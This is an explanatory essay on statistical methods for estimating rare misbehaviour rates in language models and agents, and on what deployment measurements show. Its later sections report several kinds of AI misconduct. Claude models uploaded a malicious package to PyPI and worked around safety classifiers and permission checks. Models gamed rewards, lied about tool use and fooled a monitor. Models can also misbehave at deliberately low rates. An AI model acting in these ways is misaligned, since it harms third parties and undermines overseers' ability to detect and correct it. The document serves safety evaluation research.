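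In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model before and after fine-tuning on secure code. The model had to write code that compares two secret keys without revealing anything through the running time, and it failed if it wrote an ordinary equality test. A set of 2,000 samples from each version usually contained no failures. It took a few hundred thousand samples to confirm that fine-tuning had made failures rarer.

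Several newer methods need far fewer samples, but each adds an assumption that the samples themselves can't fully check.

### Extrapolating from the worst tasks

A test of 1,000 tasks may contain no deletions and still show that some tasks are much riskier than others. Jones and colleagues use these differences to forecast what a larger set of tasks would contain. They measure the elicitation probability p of each query and convert it to a score:

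ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, shows that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at the top end:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution with such a tail. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed, and reversing the first formula turns it back into a probability:

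ψ_n = −(log n + b)/a

p_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n))

Suppose the developers test the coding agent on 1,000 tasks. According to the fitted line, one task in 100 has a deletion probability above 1 in 10,000, and one task in 1,000 has a deletion probability above 1 in 1,000. The corresponding scores are −2.22 and −1.93, so a is −8.0 and b is −22.4. The line then gives these forecasts:

| Number of tasks | Deletion probability on the worst task | Basis |
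|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 | Forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the few data points it is based on. If the second probability from the test were 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 tasks would drop from 1 in 49 to 1 in 177.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

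They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries instead of a line to the top ten. An error of one order of magnitude means a factor of ten:

| | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that underestimated the worst query | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, worst query | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Average error, share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
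| Average error, chance of at least one bad output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail method did better on every measure, and underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. But if the 72% and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the method's other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

In most of these tests, the target was a specific sentence or keyword, whose probability can be calculated without sampling. An agent can delete a test in many different ways, so developers would have to run each task many times to estimate the probability that it does so. Jones and colleagues tried a version with 100 to 500 sampled outputs per query, and the forecasts remained accurate. But 500 samples are too few to reliably measure a probability of 1 in 10,000. Jones and colleagues suggest saving samples by stopping early on queries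 that are unlikely to reach the top ten.

The method also requires risk to vary gradually between tasks. If an agent always deletes tests on one task in 10,000 and never on the others, a sample of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of measuring zero risk on every task, which leaves no line to fit. Finally, the forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Attackers change their queries in response to the model, and users find new uses for it, so a forecast from last month's tasks may not apply to next month's.

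### Making the behavior common and correcting for it

Importance sampling estimates the rate of a behavior on a fixed input. It draws samples from a different distribution, the proposal q, which produces the behavior often. Each sample y that shows the behavior gets the weight p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the original model's probability of that output and q(y) is the proposal's. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples is correct on average, provided the proposal can produce every output that shows the behavior.

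Suppose the agent deletes tests in two ways, with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000, and the developers can choose between two proposals:

| Way of deleting a test | Agent | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the file | 8 in 100,000 | 40% | 1/5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 |
| Removing the file | 2 in 100,000 | 10% | 1/5,000 | 50% | 1/25,000 |

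In 1,000 samples, the balanced proposal produces about 500 deletions, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing that sum by the 1,000 samples gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000, with an error of about 3%. Plain sampling would need 10 million episodes for the same accuracy.

The lopsided proposal also deletes tests half the time, but it almost never overwrites a file. In 90% of batches of 1,000 samples, every deletion is a removal, and the estimate is 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. Most of the other batches contain one overwritten file, which raises the estimate to eight times the true rate. The estimates are right on average, but hardly any are close to the true rate. In a typical batch, all the weights are equal, so the developers can't tell from the data that most of the agent's deletions are missing.

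Yang and colleagues split the error into these two sources. In slightly rearranged form, their formula is

(relative error)² = (1 − r + D) / (rN)

Here N is the number of samples, r is how often the proposal shows the behavior, and D, the chi-square divergence, measures how badly the proposal distorts the mix of ways the behavior occurs. D is zero for the balanced proposal and about 3,200 for the lopsided one. So 1,000 samples from the lopsided proposal are worth only about 1,600 ordinary samples, even though it deletes tests 5,000 times as often as the agent does.

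Long outputs make this harder because the weight is a product over all tokens. If a proposal makes each token of a 200-token deletion 5% too unlikely, the weight grows by a factor of about 28,500.

#### Training a copy of the model as the proposal

Iterative unalignment, a method from Yang and colleagues, trains a copy of the model to serve as the proposal. Each update uses a batch of the copy's outputs to increase a surrogate, a score that provides a training signal even when no output in the batch shows the behavior. For the coding agent, the surrogate could be the log-probability of a delete command at each step. A KL penalty keeps the copy close to the original model, and the training code strengthens the penalty when the weights in a batch become too uneven. After 300 updates, Yang and colleagues stop training the copy and draw new samples from it for the estimate.

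The tests of this method used two small models, with up to 2.6 billion parameters, and events whose true probability could be calculated independently. In most tests, the event was a particular token appearing somewhere in the next 10 to 50 tokens. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method reduced total computation, including the computation used to train the copy, by a factor of more than 800 on average. With 50-token outputs, it needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95% of estimates, while plain sampling needed 92 million.

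The savings were much smaller when the event required three tokens in a given order. The last column again includes the cost of training:

| Probability of the event | Plain samples needed | Samples needed from the trained copy | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | None (59 times more expensive) |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | None (2.4 times more expensive) |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4-fold |
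| 1 in 170,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6-fold |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |

At this accuracy, training the copy therefore isn't worthwhile for events more common than about 1 in 10,000. A developer who wants a more precise estimate would draw more samples from the same trained copy, which could make training worthwhile for more common events too.

The method fails in the same way as the lopsided proposal. When the penalty was too weak, the copy concentrated on a few easy ways of producing the event, and the estimates were far too low. Yang and colleagues also trained a copy to produce one word and used it to estimate the probability of related events. The error grew when other words also counted as the event, and when the event required additional words. A surrogate built around delete commands could have this problem if the agent usually overwrites its tests instead of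 deleting them.

### Moving samples to promising episodes

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples all text from the original model, without a proposal distribution. The method pauses generation at intervals and chooses which partial outputs to continue. It groups them by signs of how each is likely to continue, such as patterns in the model's internal activity, and gives every group about the same number of continuations. When it copies a partial output, it divides that output's weight among the copies, and when it drops one, it adds the weight to the others in the group.

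For example, the coding agent might start 1,000 episodes, each with a weight of 1/1,000. At the first pause, it has opened the test file in ten of them, which together have a weight of 1/100. The developers continue 500 episodes from this group and 500 from the rest, so each of the first 500 now has a weight of 1/50,000. If the agent deletes the test in 1% of the episodes in which it opens the file, and never otherwise, about five of these 500 episodes end in a deletion. Their combined weight is 1 in 10,000, which is the correct rate. Without the reallocation, a set of 1,000 episodes would contain a deletion about one time in ten.

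Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the partial outputs are grouped. Poor grouping only makes the estimate noisier, either because promising episodes get too few continuations or because the code drops them in favor of unpromising ones in the same group. The samples also remain useful if the developers change their definition of the behavior. A proposal trained to find removed files may miss overwritten ones, but these samples still give an unbiased estimate if the definition is broadened to include both.

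An estimate that is correct on average can still be wrong most of the time. If none of the first 1,000 episodes reached the test file, there would be no promising episodes to copy. The five deletions in the example also descend from only ten openings of the file, so they provide less evidence than five independent deletions would. For an agent that runs commands, copying an episode also requires copying its files and processes. MiRL, which restarts agents in the middle of old episodes, could exactly reproduce only about a third of its starting points.

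### Running a fine-tune in reverse

A developer who has just trained a behavior down usually still has the model from before training. ALE, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, uses the difference between the two versions to make the behavior common again. For each possible next token u, it calculates

log p_m(u) = log p_before(u) + m [log p_before(u) − log p_after(u)] − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. At m = −1 this is the fine-tuned model and at m = 0 the original one. Larger values continue past the original in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning. If training reduced the odds of a one-token failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, each step past the original makes them ten times higher, so at m = 2 they are 1 in 10.

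Without labeling any outputs, the method then measures how much the altered model differs from the original to find a setting at which failures are frequent but their rate hasn't begun to level off. In the secure-code example, it chose m = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 samples failed.

To estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate, ALE uses the slope of the log failure rate with respect to m. The average change in the log-probability of the sampled failures gives this slope, so a single batch is enough. If the slope were 1.8 per step, going back 5.5 steps would reduce the 12% failure rate to about 1 in 165,000. A 10% error in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of 2.7. The same batch can also provide an importance-sampling estimate.

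In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate that Reichherzer and colleagues had measured directly. The method needed at most about 1,000 labeled samples for failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000. Importance sampling worked better for short expressions that could fail in only one way, but its estimates were sometimes far off for longer functions that could fail in several ways. Extrapolation avoided those large errors.

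ALE assumes that the log failure rate keeps changing at about the same pace all the way back. Reichherzer and colleagues checked this assumption against measured rates, but the formula doesn't imply it. The method also requires the full token probabilities of both models, which the developers have but an outside tester may not.

These experiments used fine-tuning that targeted the failure. For the coding agent, ALE is most promising for checking whether a penalty for deleting tests has worked. If training never sampled a deletion and left its probability unchanged, ALE has no change to reverse, and larger values of m may never make deletions common. Reversing a long reinforcement-learning run would also undo some of the agent's skills, which it may need to complete a deletion.

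### How to judge an estimate

Relative mean squared error, a common measure of error, is misleading for rare events. Yang and colleagues note that an estimate ten times too high scores 81, while an estimate of zero scores only 1. By this measure, a method that always estimates zero beats one that is exactly right 98% of the time and ten times too high in the other 2%. Yang and colleagues instead measure error in orders of magnitude, treat an estimate of zero as an infinite error, and report the error that 95% of estimates stay within.

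Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, let the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. If q is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the loss is

∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, so methods that sometimes find nothing can still be compared with the rest. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When ε is negligible and α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low has the same loss as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the low estimate has nearly five times the loss of the high one.

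Parulekar and Liu compared methods for estimating how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular token, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. With balanced penalties for overestimates and underestimates, their own method was more accurate in two of the three models and nearly tied in the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could score better. That bias may be acceptable when deciding whether a model is safe to release, but it is harder to accept when measuring what training achieved, because overestimating the rate after training could hide a real improvement.

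### Getting realistic examples instead of a rate

To penalize a behavior, a developer needs examples of it, preferably ones the agent would produce itself. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tests how efficiently different methods can supply them. The target is the behavior posterior, the distribution of the model's outputs given that they show the behavior. If the coding agent deletes tests by overwriting the file four times as often as by removing it, the posterior would contain four overwritten files for every removed one.

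Xun and colleagues sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a model with 0.8 billion parameters. They used simple text rules to label seven behaviors, such as swearing or switching to Chinese. From these one billion responses, they built 21 tasks with behavior probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. A sampler passes only if at least 10% of its outputs show the behavior and each output takes no more compute than two ordinary ones. The benchmark then measures whether the sampler covers the true examples and whether its own examples are realistic.

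The simplest training method is to sample from the original model until enough true examples turn up, then fine-tune a copy on them. None of the more elaborate methods from earlier work beat it on the same budget. One produced slightly more realistic samples at its largest budget, but by less than one standard error. The elaborate methods are meant to save samples by learning from the partly trained sampler, but on the rarest tasks they often found too few examples to learn from.

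System prompts and steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity toward the behavior, needed far fewer model runs than fine-tuning on true examples, but they stopped improving after about 100,000. Fine-tuning caught up at about a million runs and continued to improve. The coverage gap is the average logarithm of how many times too unlikely the sampler makes a true example. In one case, a system prompt chosen with 19,000 runs gave a gap of 25.1, or a factor of about 80 billion, and fine-tuning with 3.7 million runs reduced it to 3.1, or a factor of 22.

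The benchmark gives each method only a yes-or-no label for each response. Iterative unalignment uses a surrogate and RePULSe's learned sampler uses a graded reward, so the benchmark's results don't show how well either would do. The responses were also at most 50 tokens long, far shorter than an agent's episode.

#### What this means for training

The benefit of supplied examples depends on how the training code weights them. If the code weights each deletion from a proposal by p/q, the expected update is the same as in ordinary training. Training no longer has to wait for a deletion, and the update is much less noisy, but the push against deletion still shrinks in proportion to the probability of deletion. If the code instead averages the update over true deletions alone, it follows the gradient of the logarithm of the deletion rate, and the push stays nearly constant. The same is true of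 RePULSE while deletions dominate its target.

With the earlier illustrative value of k = 0.1, reducing deletion from 1 in 10,000 attempts to 1 in 100,000 requires penalizing 23 deletions, and ordinary training needs 900,000 rollouts to produce them. A sampler that only just meets the benchmark's requirements could supply 23 deletions using about as much compute as 460 rollouts. But if building the sampler took a million model runs, as it did before fine-tuning matched the methods that use less compute, the developer would save nothing on this first reduction. Finding each true deletion to train the sampler on also takes about 10,000 rollouts at the start, and the developer could penalize those deletions directly instead.

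Using a system prompt to elicit deletions would take far fewer samples, but it might mostly produce deletions that the agent would never carry out unprompted. Penalizing those would reduce the agent's real deletion rate only if the training also affected how it behaves without the prompt.

A sampler that takes a lot of compute to build makes more sense if the developers want to reduce the behavior further. The next tenfold reduction takes 9 million ordinary rollouts, and a sampler they have already built might supply the deletions with little extra compute. The sampler would have to remain realistic while training changes the agent, and PosteriorBench doesn't test this because its original model stays fixed.

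## What measurements on deployed systems show about rare behavior

A trained sampler can make deletions common, but only on the tasks a developer gives it, and nobody knows in advance what users will ask of a new agent. The best available guide is what users asked of the previous agent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests a forecasting method based on this idea. OpenAI calls the method Deployment Simulation.

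### Replaying real conversations

The researchers pick a random user message from recent conversations with a released model and delete everything after it. The unreleased model then writes the next response, and a grader model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or invented tool results. The share of responses that show each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same grader on its real conversations and compare the rates.

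Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They excluded conversations with attached files and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's API and its coding agent, Codex.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its predictions on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the April predictions.

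### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared it with Deployment Simulation on disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. In 13 cases, the rate in real use changed by at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, which appeared in real use but never in that test for any of the four models. Over all 27 cases, including those where the rate barely moved, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

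According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Some were much further off, as these rates per 100,000 responses show:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
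| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Deployment Simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But its forecasts were closer than a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same on only 11 of the 20 misbehaviors, and they were no more accurate on average. They were closer on eight of the 11 misbehaviors whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on those, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which ones they will be.

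The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. If the forecast used all 200,000 or so GPT-5.2 conversations, its rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases, while the actual rate would have produced about 70. Chance in sampling can't explain an error that large. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, they found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

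Detecting calculator hacking is also the method's main success. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of the simulated responses would have found it before release. But Williams and colleagues ran that audit in retrospect, and the behavior was fairly common. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1's calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the study. The result is therefore weak evidence that the audit could find a new behavior that occurs a few times in a million responses.

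Real conversations help with the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested. When GPT-5.2 was asked whether a transcript came from an evaluation, its answer was yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests.

### The lowest rate the method can measure

OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one in 200,000 messages, a figure from the announcement rather than the paper. For new kinds of misbehavior, the paper uses a higher threshold of about one in 35,000. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A behavior at the threshold would appear 20 times on average in that many conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

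The announcement doesn't derive its lower figure, but a behavior that occurs once in 200,000 responses would appear once on average in a sample the size of those from the three older models. By the formula for a sighting, rarer behaviors can easily escape even the largest sample:

| Rate per response | Chance of a sighting in 200,000 | Chance of a sighting in 700,000 | Cases per billion responses |
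|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 35,000 | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 28,600 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 63% | 97% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 18% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2% | 7% | 100 |

A misbehavior at OpenAI's limit would occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. The example training run of 2.05 million rollouts, with k = 0.1, leaves a consistently penalized behavior at a rate of about one in 205,000, almost exactly at this limit. Training could therefore make test deletion too rare for such a simulation to measure while users still encountered it thousands of times.

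Grading errors also matter more at these rates. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 200,000 responses, and the grader catches every case but also wrongly flags one in every 100,000 harmless responses. Then two of every three flagged responses are harmless, and the measured rate is three times the true one.

To measure lower rates, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, as importance sampling does. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest conversations, which could also help. Neither approach would find a behavior that depends on a new feature of the product, because old conversations don't involve that feature.

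### Agents and public conversations

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder because its commands change files and contact other systems. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 episodes in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast, so a language model simulated the results of its commands. The simulator had access to the original episode, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier commands and results, and read-only network services. Another model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same episode and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these resources, the rate was 11.6%.

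This makes the method usable for the agent that deletes tests, but it doesn't make deletions easier to find. If the agent deleted tests in one of every 10,000 episodes, a sample of 120,000 episodes would contain about 12 deletions. If the rate were one in a million, the same sample would have an 89% chance of containing none.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the ChatGPT forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 conversations with each of three models. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error on misaligned actions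 from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Old public conversations can therefore give a rough idea of which misbehaviors are common, at least for OpenAI's chat models, but 100,000 of them are too few to measure rates much below one in 30,000.

### Misconduct that Anthropic's audits didn't predict

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were prompted to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

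Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The audits had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When Anthropic built simulated exercises of this kind, the share of 150 runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, was:

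| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |

These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated auditor tried to provoke misconduct. The models also took such actions only when they had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake.

Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other internal work, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts. Most of the transcripts searched gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves when it has the chance. The gap between one in 69 million and 82% shows that this is an extreme case of a behavior that is common on rare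 inputs. A few runs of a suitable exercise would probably have revealed it, while a million transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the seven runs.

Even a search this large can miss cases. Anthropic's earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the set that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic also tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it treated everything as simulated, based on the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A developer who counted misconduct with this monitor could get a rate 50 times too low.

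In routine monitoring, the measured rate of a rare behavior also depends on whether it is counted per completion or per task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These behaviors occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but an agent may need many completions to finish one task. If a task took 100 completions and the cases were independent, a rate of 0.01% per completion would mean that about 1% of tasks contained at least one case.

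### Cheating during training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes attempts to keep training from rewarding misconduct. In February, Anthropic undid three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task properly. One sign was that the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. Meanwhile, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and put them back only after fixing them.

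Some flawed environments still got through. Automated monitors flagged some of them, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. In its September assessment, Anthropic said that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that finding the most concerning behaviors before release remains difficult.

To test the effects of such flaws, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. It then put the model in a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did. Rewarding cheating on training tasks therefore made a much more serious behavior common.

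### Why a rate in deployment doesn't reveal its cause

Suppose a developer finds that the coding agent deletes a test in one of every 100,000 episodes after release. Very different training histories could produce that rate:

| What happened in training | Deletion rate before training | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Training never sampled a deletion | 1 in 100,000 | None |
| The checker missed deletions and rewarded them | 1 in 1 million | Ten times more common |
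| Penalties worked only in the kinds of projects sampled | 1 in 100 | Eliminated except in 1 project in 1,000 |

The right response depends on the training history. If the checker rewards deletions, developers have to fix it before they train any further. If penalties worked only in the projects where they were applied, developers need to train on a wider range of projects.

Comparing successive models doesn't establish whether penalties in training reduced a misbehavior, because usage changes too. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehavior varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of that variation. A drop after a training run could therefore come from different users or new instructions rather than the penalties.

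Training records can rule out some explanations for the incidents. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated. At that rate, 2.05 million rollouts would contain about 500 cases, so training did sample behavior similar to that in the incidents, but milder. These cases became less common as training went on, so they probably weren't consistently rewarded.

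A broader and milder category, in which the model recognized a rule but argued its way around it, fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 1.7% midway and was at 2.0% late. In the two-action model with k = 0.1, consistent penalties would bring such a behavior below one in 1,000 within about 10,000 rollouts. The leveling off suggests that many cases went unpenalized, although classifier errors or a changing mix of tasks could also explain it.

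The training tasks may also have been too narrow. Anthropic had removed several environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and it now calls the removal a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more such environments scored 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. As in the earlier work on blackmail by Claude models, adding the right kind of training material changed behavior in other situations. But even with its full training records, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning.

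All of these counts also assume that a model doesn't deliberately limit how often it misbehaves. Research in 2026 found that models can take an action at very low rates when instructed to, and Anthropic also tests for this ability. A behavior's absence from a finite sample therefore does not prove that the model will never show it.
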